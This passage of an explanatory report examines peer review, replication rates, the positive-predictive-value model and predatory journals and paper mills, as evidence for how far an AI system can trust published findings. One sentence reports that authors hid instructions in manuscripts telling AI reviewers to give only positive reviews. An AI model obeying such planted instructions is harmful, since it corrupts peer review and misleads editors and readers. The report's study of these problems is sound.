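The improvement has limits. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in one group of randomised trials. An additional review against a standard reporting checklist might improve papers slightly, but *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the trial that suggested this as inconclusive. A preliminary study presented to the Peer Review Congress did judge the BMJ's process effective at detecting and managing study errors, but it covered only 12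 articles and 45 reviewers.

Peer review may also improve papers before anyone submits them. Authors who expect sceptical reviewers have a reason to check their tables and drop claims they can't defend. Neither the planted errors nor Goodman's comparison could measure this effect, because it would already be present in the submitted manuscripts.

### Language models as reviewers and authors

All the experiments so far had human reviewers, but that is no longer a safe assumption at ICLR, the conference that accepted OvertonBench. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that a detector called Pangram classified over 21% of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as generated by language models, although the conference prohibited such reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this estimate comes from an industry report that was not peer reviewed, so a strict publication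 rule might exclude it.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) explains that its counts mostly reflect reviews with little human editing, so the true extent of AI use is probably greater. The counts may miss reviewers who reach a judgement and then ask a model to improve the wording, but that use seems a much smaller problem than reviewers never reading the paper.

AI assistance could make reviewing better or worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference in which reviewers changed their reports after receiving feedback from a model. But Russo Latona and colleagues reported in *The AI review lottery* (2025) that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found manuscripts in which authors had hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only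 positive reviews.

The best AI systems do well when researchers repeat the planted-error experiments with them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system in each field found 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Two open models built for reviewing machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in those papers, so how much an AI review catches depends heavily on the system used.

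The best rates are far above the quarter to a third that human reviewers managed, but the two aren't directly comparable because the papers and errors were different, and a human reviewer may stop after finding enough to reject a paper. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, and a system that objected to every sentence would catch most planted errors. All seven errors that every system missed in his test involved information he had deleted from a paper. Human reviewers face the same difficulty when authors leave out an analysis that didn't work.

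Using several models helps less than it might seem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared errors made it equivalent to about two independent votes. The publication rule was appealing partly because people other than the AI developer would decide which claims were reasonable. If a reviewer pastes a paper into a chatbot and submits the reply, a developer's model may have made that decision instead. A similar model could later miss the same errors and cite the paper in an answer as peer-reviewed.

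AI systems have also begun to write papers that pass review. The developers of The AI Scientist, which runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) lists one acceptance and two rejections. The successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). The developers withdrew it, as they had planned for any AI-generated paper, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise.

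A workshop is an easier test than a main conference, and one success in three attempts is a small sample. An AI-written paper can also be correct. But reviewers have often assumed that somebody did the work the manuscript describes. When a system can easily produce a convincing manuscript, good writing and a sensible structure become weaker evidence that anyone did the work.

Agents4Science, held in 2025, was the first conference with AI agents as both primary authors and reviewers, according to its organisers' paper, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). Human co-authors and additional human reviewers also took part. The AI reviewers were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, given sample ICLR reviews to imitate, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by a team that submitted a paper to the conference. Anyone applying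 the publication rule would have to decide whether a paper accepted there counts as peer-reviewed. If peer review means assessment by other researchers, acceptance based on AI reviews alone shouldn't count, but a database entry may not show who wrote the reviews.

### What an AI system can infer from one acceptance

Suppose that half of all manuscripts on some question have a serious flaw. Suppose also that journals accept every sound manuscript, and accept a flawed one only when all three reviewers miss the flaw, which happens 34% of the time. After one round of submissions, 26% of accepted papers are flawed. If researchers resubmit rejected papers unchanged to up to two more journals, 42% of the papers eventually published are flawed.

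The starting figure of 50% is arbitrary, and real authors correct some of their mistakes. Still, the calculation shows why acceptance by one particular journal can be better evidence than publication somewhere. The publication rule normally relies on publication somewhere, which is even weaker evidence because some journals skip review altogether.

Acceptance by a journal is also better evidence for some claims than for others. Reviewers can judge from a manuscript whether a study had a suitable comparison group and whether its conclusion goes beyond its results, although they often miss such problems. They can do much less to confirm that the measurements are real or that the code did what the authors describe. An AI system should therefore give a reviewed paper some credit for its reasoning, but shouldn't tell a user that reviewers have verified its data.

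Peer review is most informative when only one side of a dispute has been through it. It hardly helps in choosing between the two acetaminophen reviews, because reviewers approved both.

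## Estimating how many published claims fail when retested

The two acetaminophen reviews can't both be right about the drug. Before an AI system treats publication as a sign that a claim is reasonable, it would help to know how often published claims are wrong. Some researchers have estimated this from assumptions about how research works, and others have repeated batches of published studies to see how many findings held up.

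### Calculating the share of findings that are true

The share of positive findings that are true is called their positive predictive value (PPV). The term comes from medical testing, where it means the share of people with a positive test who really have the disease. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied it to research with this formula:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}$$

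*R* is the odds, before anyone tests a claim, that it is true. It equals the number of true claims that researchers in a field test divided by the number of false ones. The term 1−β is a study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. The chance that a study finds an effect when none exists is α, which is 5% by convention.

Suppose the researchers in a field test 1,000 claims and *R* is 0.25, so 200 of the claims are true and 800 are false. If power is 0.5, they detect 100 of the 200 true effects. If α is 0.05, they also find 40 effects among the 800 false claims. They now have 140 positive findings, of which 100 are true:

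$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.05} = \frac{0.125}{0.175} \approx 71\%$$

This assumes that everyone carries out one planned analysis and reports it honestly. Ioannidis therefore added a bias term, *u*, for the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. They might leave out inconvenient patients, for example, or try several outcomes and write up the one that worked. The formula becomes

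$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R + u\beta R}{R + \alpha - \beta R + u - u\alpha + u\beta R}$$

If *u* is 0.2, bias turns a fifth of the negative results into positive ones. The researchers had missed 100 true effects and now report 20 of them. They had also correctly found nothing for 760 false claims, and now report effects for 152 of those. That makes 312 positive findings, of which only 120 are true:

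$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.125 + 0.025}{0.39} \approx 38\%$$

If the amount of bias stayed the same, bigger studies could raise the PPV to only 51%, even with perfect statistical power.

Competition between teams has a similar effect. If ten unbiased teams test each claim and one positive result is enough to establish it, the PPV is again about 38%. This is another reason the one-paper rule weakens as studies accumulate.

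In "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False", Ioannidis estimated that a positive finding from a large, well-run randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working. For an exploratory study of disease in a population, he put the figure at about 20%, even with good statistical power, if there was one true claim for every ten false ones. His estimate for searches through thousands of genes was far lower. He argued that most research resembles the weaker designs, so most published findings are false.

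### Objections to the calculation

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured the inputs. Wren (2005) objected in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks* that we can't know how likely a claim was to be true before anyone studied it. The estimate depends heavily on that likelihood. If *R* were 1 instead of 0.25 in the biased example, the PPV would be 71% instead of 38%, and most findings would be true.

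Goodman and Greenland (2007), replying to Ioannidis under the same title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they thought his proof was partly circular, because the only study designs whose findings came out more than 50% likely to be true were ones he had given at least even odds at the start. They also objected that his model treats every study, however good, as weak evidence.

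The reason is easier to see in a version of the formula from Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*. The odds that a claim is true after a positive result are the odds before the study multiplied by how many times as likely a positive result is when the claim is true as when it is false. Without bias, that multiplier is 0.5/0.05, or 10, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5. With *u* at 0.2, the multiplier falls to 2.5, and no study can raise it above 5, because a fifth of all negative results become positive. In the example, the PPV therefore cannot exceed 56%, however many patients take part.

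That seems too pessimistic for a large trial with a plan published in advance. In a further reply under the same title, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that his formulas work with any value of α and any amount of bias, and that in his own examples the probability that a finding is true ranged from 0.1% to 85%. He added that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which is fairly weak evidence. The two sides mostly disagree about how much bias is typical, which the formula can't determine.

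The model also treats each claim as either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* questions this assumption because real effects can be large, small or negligible. A headline about a drug that lowers blood pressure by a trivial amount would mislead readers, even though the finding isn't quite a false positive.

*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication raises the PPV in this model. In the unbiased example, a second positive study would raise it from 71% to 96%. With bias, it would rise only from 38% to 61%, and if both studies had the same flaw, it might not rise at all. The paper also cites a survey of genetic research in which only six of 166 associations studied at least three times replicated consistently.

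### Repeating studies in psychology and social science

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the first large replication test of a whole field. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. They used the original materials where possible, asked the original authors to comment on their plans, and publicly registered those plans before collecting data.

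Of the 100 original studies, 97 reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have detected them again. Only 35 (36%) produced a statistically significant result in the same direction.

Statistical significance is a crude test, because a replication can narrowly miss the threshold while finding nearly the same effect. The collaboration therefore also used other definitions of success. The teams judged that they had replicated the original result in 39% of the studies. In 47% of cases, the original effect size fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the new data. Combining the old and new data left 68% of the effects significant, but that assumes the original results were unbiased.

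*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated 21 experiments published in the two journals between 2010 and 2015, with samples about five times as large on average. Thirteen (62%) succeeded by the significance test, and the success rate was between 57% and 67% by other measures. Effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the original studies.

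The most recent and broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals in fields from business to sociology. By the significance test, 55% of the claims succeeded, or 49% when each paper was counted once, however many of its claims were tested.

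They then applied 12 other measures, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure came from pooling the original and new data, so the original result counted as part of the evidence for its own replication. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's confidence interval. A replication can also fail this test by finding a larger effect than the original.

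The effects shrank by more than the success rates suggest. The median correlation, a measure from 0 to 1 (ignoring direction) of how closely two things are related, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation between people, and one of 0.10 for 1%. Many findings counted as replicated would therefore matter much less in practice than originally reported.

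SCORE also included a more basic check of whether other researchers could get the same numbers from the same data. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* describes the sample as 600 papers from 62 journals. According to the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes research transparency, about half of the claims evaluated were reproduced precisely and about three-quarters at least approximately. A finding that passes this check can still be false, but a paper that fails it has a problem that reviewers could have found only with the data and code, which they seldom see.

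### Repeating experiments in laboratory biology

Experiments on cells and animals are harder to repeat. Researchers in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*). One obstacle was that the data they needed to calculate effect sizes and plan the replications were publicly accessible for only four of the 193 experiments (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

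Of the 97 positive effects for which the original papers gave usable numbers, 43% were significant in the same direction when repeated. If the original effects had been accurate, about 87% should have been. Ignoring significance, 79% of the effects were in the same direction as the original, though chance alone would produce 50%. Only 18% of the original effect sizes fell within the replication's confidence interval. The median effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments.

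Of the 15 findings of no effect that the researchers could assess in the same way, 12 (80%) succeeded on at least three of five measures, compared with 40% of the positive effects. The sample is small, but the difference is a reason not to apply a failure rate for positive findings to a paper that reports no effect.

The cancer papers were prominent. To study ordinary papers, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative selected experiments from a broad range of articles that Brazilian researchers had published over two decades. It limited the experiments to three common methods: a test of whether cells are alive, a measure of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, reports the results.

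The organisers planned for three laboratories to repeat each of 60 experiments. The laboratories completed 143 of the 180 planned replications, but a committee that hadn't seen the results rejected 53 of them for reasons such as departures from the protocol or samples that were too small. That left 90 replications of 45 experiments. When the organisers combined the replications of each experiment, 20% of the experiments had a significant result in the original direction. The highest replication rate on any of their five measures was 44%. The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

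The organisers later discussed each experiment with the laboratories and found errors in their own data that they had missed in an earlier round of checks. They revised 26 of the replications as a result.

| Project | Positive findings retested | Significant in the same direction | Range across all measures | Typical size of the new effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, psychology | 97 | 36% | 36–68% | About half the original |
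| Camerer and colleagues, social science | 21 | 62% | 57–67% | About half the original |
| Errington and colleagues, cancer biology | 97 effects from 19 papers | 43% | 18–79% | 85% smaller |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, laboratory biology | 45 | 20% | 20–44% | 8% difference, originally 80% |
| Tyner and colleagues, social and behavioural science | 274 claims from 164 papers | 49% of papers | 29–75% | Correlation of 0.10, originally 0.25 |

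Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the Center for Open Science, worked on all of the projects except the Brazilian one. Those projects may therefore share assumptions about how to run and judge a replication. But the Brazilian team worked separately and found an even lower success rate, so the overlap in organisers probably doesn't explain the failures.

### What a failed replication shows

A replication can fail even though the original claim is true. The Open Science Collaboration wrote that its project had not established any of the 100 effects as true or false. Researchers have since argued about how many of the failures to blame on the original studies.

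One reply is that the replications were too small. Most of the projects calculated their power by assuming that the original effect size was right, but published effects tend to be exaggerated. In SCORE, the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original but, by a standard approximation, only about a 63% chance of detecting one half that size. Low power was an even bigger problem in Brazil, where measurements varied more in the replications than in the original papers. When the organisers kept only the experiments with adequate power, the success rate, judged by statistical significance, rose only from 20% to 26%.

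Replications may also fail because conditions have changed. In a 2016 comment on the psychology project, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected that some replications differed greatly from the original studies. One used Italian participants to repeat a study of Americans' attitudes towards African Americans. Even a careful team has to decide what to keep the same. Tyner and colleagues ask whether a replication of a 2009 study that used President Obama as an example of a leader should use Obama again or the current president.

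Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this explanation in *Many Labs 5* (2020). They took ten psychology replications whose designs the original researchers had criticised beforehand, revised the protocols with help from expert reviewers, and ran both versions in several laboratories with much larger samples. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the unrevised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Improving the protocols therefore made little difference to the results in these ten studies.

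In SCORE, about 10% of the papers' replications found a statistically significant pattern opposed to the original one. If the original effects didn't exist, chance should produce a significant result in the opposite direction only about 2.5% of the time. Some of those effects may depend on the place, period or people studied, and some of the original analyses may have been biased.

Critics can also reasonably say that the projects didn't retest a representative sample. SCORE began with 1,500 eligible papers, but teams started work on only 198 and finished 164. They tended to choose studies that were affordable and matched their skills. The psychology project left out many studies that needed brain scanners, monkeys or other scarce resources. Nobody knows whether the omitted studies would have done better or worse, but the choice of sample clearly affects the estimate. Errington and colleagues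 cite a count of 307 psychology replications, including many from outside the 2015 project, in which 64% succeeded.

All five projects concentrated on positive findings, which makes some decline inevitable. A result that crossed the significance threshold partly by luck will tend to be weaker when retested. This selection makes the projects an unfair test of all research, but it matters less for judging a publication rule. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so an AI system searching the literature for support draws from a sample skewed in the same way.

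Researchers also disagree about how often published findings should replicate. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects ideas to test in patients. They are concerned that so many of the selected ideas don't replicate, but note that nobody knows how often the machine correctly rejects an idea. Many false positives are acceptable in screening if it rarely misses a useful drug and later trials catch the mistakes. But a patient who asks a chatbot about a new cancer compound has no later trial to catch a mistake in the answer.

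In 2023 it looked as if better methods could nearly solve the problem. John Protzko and colleagues, including Nosek, published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's experiments, using large samples, plans registered in advance and full disclosure of their methods. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and that effects were 97% as large as the original when one laboratory repeated another's finding. They attributed these results to the rigorous methods.

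Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer questioned whether the team had planned that analysis in advance, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors were concerned, among other things, that hypotheses were misstated, that the analyses behind the paper's main claim were not preregistered, and that people who already knew the data chose the outcomes. The authors accepted that they had wrongly described the whole project as preregistered, but disputed the other concerns.

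After the retraction, the paper is no longer good evidence that rigorous methods help, though they may still help and the 86% figure may still be right. Even without the retraction, it would have been weak evidence that those methods caused the high success rate, because the study had no comparison group of experiments done without them. A strict publication rule would have admitted the paper's conclusion for more than ten months before the retraction.

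### A base rate for one published finding

A replication rate isn't the same as the share of claims that are true. In SCORE, 49% of papers replicated. If all the real effects were as large as originally reported, about 48% of the claims would have to be real to produce that result. If the real effects were only half as large, the replications would have missed many of them, so about 77% of the claims would have to be real. These figures are rough because they assume that every study had the median power and that claims that aren't real have no effect at all. But they show why a 49% replication rate doesn't mean that half of social science is false. The 77% estimate also implies that the original papers typically reported real effects at twice their true size.

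Even a real association can be explained incorrectly. If someone repeated the Swedish acetaminophen study in Norway, the conventional analysis might well find the same small association. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication can share a flaw, so that the result is repeatable but misinterpreted. In fields that rely on observational data, the replication rate therefore probably overstates how often the causal claims that users usually care about are correct.

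Replication rates differ between fields, but the differences are hard to measure. In the psychology project, 50% of findings in cognitive psychology (the study of memory, attention and so on) replicated, compared with 25% in social psychology. In SCORE, rates ranged from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but with only 24 papers in economics and 13 in education, chance could easily explain the gap. Two drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, reported confirming 25% and 11%, respectively, of the promising findings they retested in cancer and related fields, but they released too few details for anyone to check what went wrong.

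None of the five projects retested large clinical trials, which matter most for many medical questions. The nearest evidence is a 2005 study in *JAMA*, also by Ioannidis, which followed up 45 famous claims that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted or weakened nine of the 39 claims that came from randomised trials, and five of the six that didn't. Six studies are far too few to estimate a failure rate for observational research, and other researchers had never properly retested some of the remaining 31 claims. Still, the contrast fits the PPV model's prediction that study design makes a large difference.

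If the only information available is that a positive finding appeared in a respected social-science journal, a system could reasonably give it about an even chance of replicating. For a single experiment on cells or animals, about one in three seems fair, which falls between the Brazilian and cancer results. For a large randomised trial, three in four is a reasonable guess, but there is less evidence for it. The system should describe these figures as chances of replication and allow a wide margin around each. In fields where replicators have measured how much effects shrink, it should also assume that the real effect is half the published size or less. It should apply these estimates cautiously to fields such as physics and to papers in obscure journals, since the replication projects didn't cover either.

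A claim with an even chance of replicating can still be reasonable in Sorensen and colleagues' sense, since a single positive study often provides suggestive but inconclusive evidence. In the unbiased example, publishing a positive finding raised the chance that a claim was true from 20% to 71%, and even with bias the chance rose to 38%. The problem arises when a system repeats a claim without saying that it rests on one study. If an answer relies on three unrelated findings, each with an even chance of replicating, the chance that all three would replicate is one in eight.

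Like the experiments on peer review, these projects can't show how much publication itself adds, because they had no unpublished claims for comparison.

A base rate is also only a starting point, and the system should set it aside as soon as it has direct evidence about the claim, such as a replication or a good systematic review. There are dozens of studies on acetaminophen and several comparisons of siblings, so how often single findings fail when retested has almost no bearing on what the system should tell the pregnant woman.

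## Screening out paper mills and predatory journals

The replication projects mostly retested papers from established journals, and those papers usually reported studies that had really been done. An AI system that searches the whole literature can't assume either. A predatory journal charges authors and claims to review papers but does little or no review, so even honest work published there hasn't had the review that the publication rule relies on. A paper mill is a business that produces fabricated or low-quality papers and sells authorship on them. Many of those papers appear alongside sound research in journals that do review. A system can therefore ignore predatory journals with little loss, but ignoring every journal that has published a paper from a mill would exclude a great deal of sound research.

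### Journals that don't review

Predatory journals spread with open access, in which anyone can read a paper for free and its authors often pay a fee to publish it. *Unveiling the Predators* (Šamárek and Martinek, 2026) estimates that authors paid $2.76 billion in these fees in 2023, up from $0.59 billion in 2014. Many open-access journals review papers carefully, but a journal that charges for each paper it accepts loses income whenever it rejects one. *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) reports that Daniel Acuña, a computer scientist, receives emails several times a week from supposed editors who offer to publish his papers for a large fee.

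In 2013 John Bohannon, a reporter for the journal *Science*, tested how many open-access journals would accept a fake study with flaws that a competent reviewer should have noticed. He submitted versions of the study, which described a cancer drug extracted from lichen, to 304 journals under invented names. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) reports that when *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, an acceptance rate of 62% among those that had decided. Another 29 journals looked abandoned, and 20 were still considering the paper.

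Reviewers in the experiments with planted errors read the manuscript but missed most of the problems, whereas most of the journals Bohannon tested seem not to have asked anyone to read his paper. Only 36 of his 304 submissions drew comments recognising the flaws, the BMJ (2013) reported, and 16 of those 36 journals accepted the paper anyway. Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so his test can't show whether open-access journals are worse.

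Bohannon's method identifies bad journals only by deceiving them one at a time. In 2019, 43 researchers, publishers, funders and patients from ten countries met in Ottawa to agree on a definition of predatory journals that others could apply. Their definition, published in *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019), covers journals that put their own interest ahead of scholarship and show false or misleading information, departures from good editorial practice, a lack of transparency, or aggressive and indiscriminate invitations to authors.

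The definition leaves out the quality of peer review, which the group thought was impossible to assess because many legitimate journals don't publish their reviewers' reports either. It also leaves out the intent to deceive, partly because a predatory journal can be hard to tell from one that is merely short of money. The first omission is a problem for the publication rule, which excludes predatory journals because they don't review papers. Anyone applying the rule has to infer that review is missing from other signs, such as an editorial board that nobody can verify.

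Grudniewicz and colleagues also describe a woman with breast cancer who had exhausted the standard treatments. Her alternative-medicine practitioner gave her an article about vitamin infusions, and both of them saw it as grounds for hope until her son-in-law recognised the journal as predatory. A chatbot that only checked whether the article existed would have made the same mistake as the practitioner. Checking whether other papers cite the article may not help either. *Medical articles in questionable journals are less impactful than those in non-questionable* (2022) reports that researchers still cite such articles extensively, and a citation in a better journal can make the claim look respectable.

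### How a paper mill operates

A paper mill can produce many papers from one template. In cancer biology, for example, it might write a paper about how a molecule affects a tumour, then substitute a different molecule and tumour and reuse the images. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for traces of this on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. They linked 2,213 papers that commenters had found to share images with other papers. The papers formed clusters, and almost every cluster was concentrated in a few years and a few publishers, as you would expect if mills made papers in batches and placed them together. The duplicated images imply that the experiments didn't happen as described, but journals had retracted only 34% of the papers.

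The mill then sells places on the list of authors. Its customers often need publications to graduate or win promotion. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write one for them, or written one for someone else. When strangers buy places on the same paper, its authors may come from several countries and have no obvious reason to work together.

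Someone also has to get the paper accepted. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to track the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a business that listed journals in which it could guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One of the journals, which covered HIV/AIDS care, published an article on how to roast hazelnuts. Scopus, a large index of research journals, included 39 of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. After Scopus removed one group of journals, ARDA took them off its website and added new ones.

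A guarantee like ARDA's is easier to keep with help from inside the journal. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could check whether some editors accepted suspicious papers more often than chance would explain. They identified 45 such editors, 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. About 6% of the papers these editors handled were retracted, compared with less than 0.2% of everyone else's. A high rate is expected, because Richardson and colleagues picked out many of these editors for their retractions, but it is striking that so few people handled so many of the retracted papers. Some of these editors had also sent most of their own submissions to one another.

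Paper mills can also get papers published through special issues, which collect papers on one theme. The journal often lets a guest editor from outside its staff choose reviewers and recommend acceptance. If the guest editor works with a mill, or is an invented person, the mill's papers can be accepted without real review.

Hindawi, an open-access publisher that relied heavily on special issues, had done well in Bohannon's test. Two of its journals rejected his fake paper, and an executive, Paul Peters, told him he was relieved that the system worked. In 2023 Hindawi's journals retracted about 8,000 papers because they came from paper mills, according to *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025). In the retraction notices, Hindawi typically listed signs such as irrelevant citations, meaningless text and manipulated peer review, and said it had not investigated whether the authors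 knew about these problems. The total therefore counts papers that Hindawi no longer trusted, and some of their authors may have been honest. Wiley, which had bought Hindawi in 2021, later dropped the name.

Richardson and colleagues combined several specialists' collections into a set of 32,786 suspected mill papers to estimate how fast the problem is growing. The number of these papers has doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubles about every 15 years. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may come from people looking harder, but they also say that experts believe most mill papers remain undetected. The true number could therefore be far higher than the count, even if it is growing more slowly.

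### Formulaic papers that use real data

A mill doesn't have to fabricate anything. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from thousands of Americans, and anyone can download the data. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that a group could pair up the variables and look for significant relationships with no hypothesis in mind. The survey's reputation would then give the resulting paper instant credibility.

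Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched ten years of literature for NHANES papers that linked one variable to one health condition. They found 341 papers in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, note that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals.

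Depression was the most common subject. In 28 papers, researchers reported a significant association between depression and another factor, such as vitamin D, dental health or blood cadmium, and none of the papers adjusted for the number of other associations being tested. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple tests to the 28 results as a single set, only 13 remained significant, and the vitamin D result wasn't one of them.

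This doesn't show that the 15 associations are false. But the correction may be too lenient, since nobody knows how many variables the researchers tried before they found one worth publishing. The latest survey has more than 700 variables. If none of them were related to depression, testing them all would still produce about 35 significant results.

The researchers could also choose which years of survey data to use. Of 14 papers on a measure of inflammation, only four used all the available data. Two of the 14 examined the measure's relationship with diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had the relevant data from 1999 onwards.

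Suchak and colleagues warn that mills could easily use this method, but they don't show that mills wrote these papers. Who wrote them makes little difference to the publication rule, because each paper reports real data that could have contradicted its claim and so satisfies even the stricter wording that excludes mere mentions.

Requiring two papers may not help either. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* reports 411 NHANES papers that examined the same pair of variables as at least one other paper. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. In 95 cases, exactly two papers covered the same pair. A program that counts papers could count these as independent confirmation, even though both used the same survey, so it should count datasets instead.

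### Journal lists and indexes

The simplest screen is a list of journals to avoid or trust. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, ran the best-known list of suspected predatory journals until he took it down in January 2017. The company Cabells sells one list of predatory journals and another of journals it has verified. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) lists only journals it has approved after volunteers check them against published criteria.

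These lists contradict one another. Grudniewicz and colleagues found 72 journals that were on at least one list of predatory journals and at least one list of legitimate ones. Bohannon's experiment also roughly tested two of the lists. He reported that, among journals that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list of suspected predatory journals accepted the fake paper, as did 45% of those in the DOAJ. The DOAJ has since tightened its criteria.

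A journal missing from every approved list may be new, because the DOAJ requires a year of publishing before a journal can apply. Errors on the journal's website have been one way to spot a predatory publisher. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals*, a comparison from 2017, found spelling and grammatical errors on the homepages of 66% of suspected predatory journals, 6% of legitimate open-access journals and 3% of subscription journals. Such errors are becoming a less useful clue, because generative AI can now quickly produce a polished website with convincing policies, as *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* warns.

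A system could instead accept only journals in a selective index such as Scopus or Web of Science. Both remove journals whose standards fall, but not many. By June 2025, Scopus had discontinued only 58 of 8,730 journals that were also in the DOAJ, or 0.66%, according to *Editorial Predictors of the Discontinuation of Open Access Scientific Journals in Scopus*. Some of the 8,730 may simply be good journals, since they had passed the checks of both Scopus and the DOAJ. But Richardson and colleagues calculate that each index removes about a hundred journals a year, and that about ten times as many journals publish paper-mill papers.

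A program that matches journals by title can make mistakes even with a correct list, because scammers sometimes hijack a journal by copying its name and website or taking over its web address. Richardson and colleagues suspected that 17 of the 188 journals ARDA had advertised were hijacked.

### Classifying journals automatically

Checking journals by hand is slow, so several teams have trained software to do it. One tool, AJPD, was trained on the text of journal websites. On its own test, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of predatory journals a tool catches with the share of its flags that are right. But when Jaime Teixeira da Silva and colleagues ran it on the 50 leading business journals that the *Financial Times* uses to rank business schools, it marked 44 of them as suspected predatory journals, according to Šamárek and Martinek. It may have done so badly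 because the developers took many of their examples of legitimate journals from the DOAJ, which lists only open-access journals, while most of the *Financial Times* journals charge subscriptions.

Acuña's team published a more cautious tool in *Science Advances* in 2025. According to Lius in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, they trained it on nearly 13,000 journals that the DOAJ had approved and about 2,500 that it had not. The tool uses a journal's website and data such as its editors' affiliations and how often its authors cite themselves. When the team ran it on about 15,200 open-access journals, it flagged 1,437, of which they judged 1,092 questionable and 345 false positives, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect predatory journals*. They estimated that it missed about 1,780 other questionable journals.

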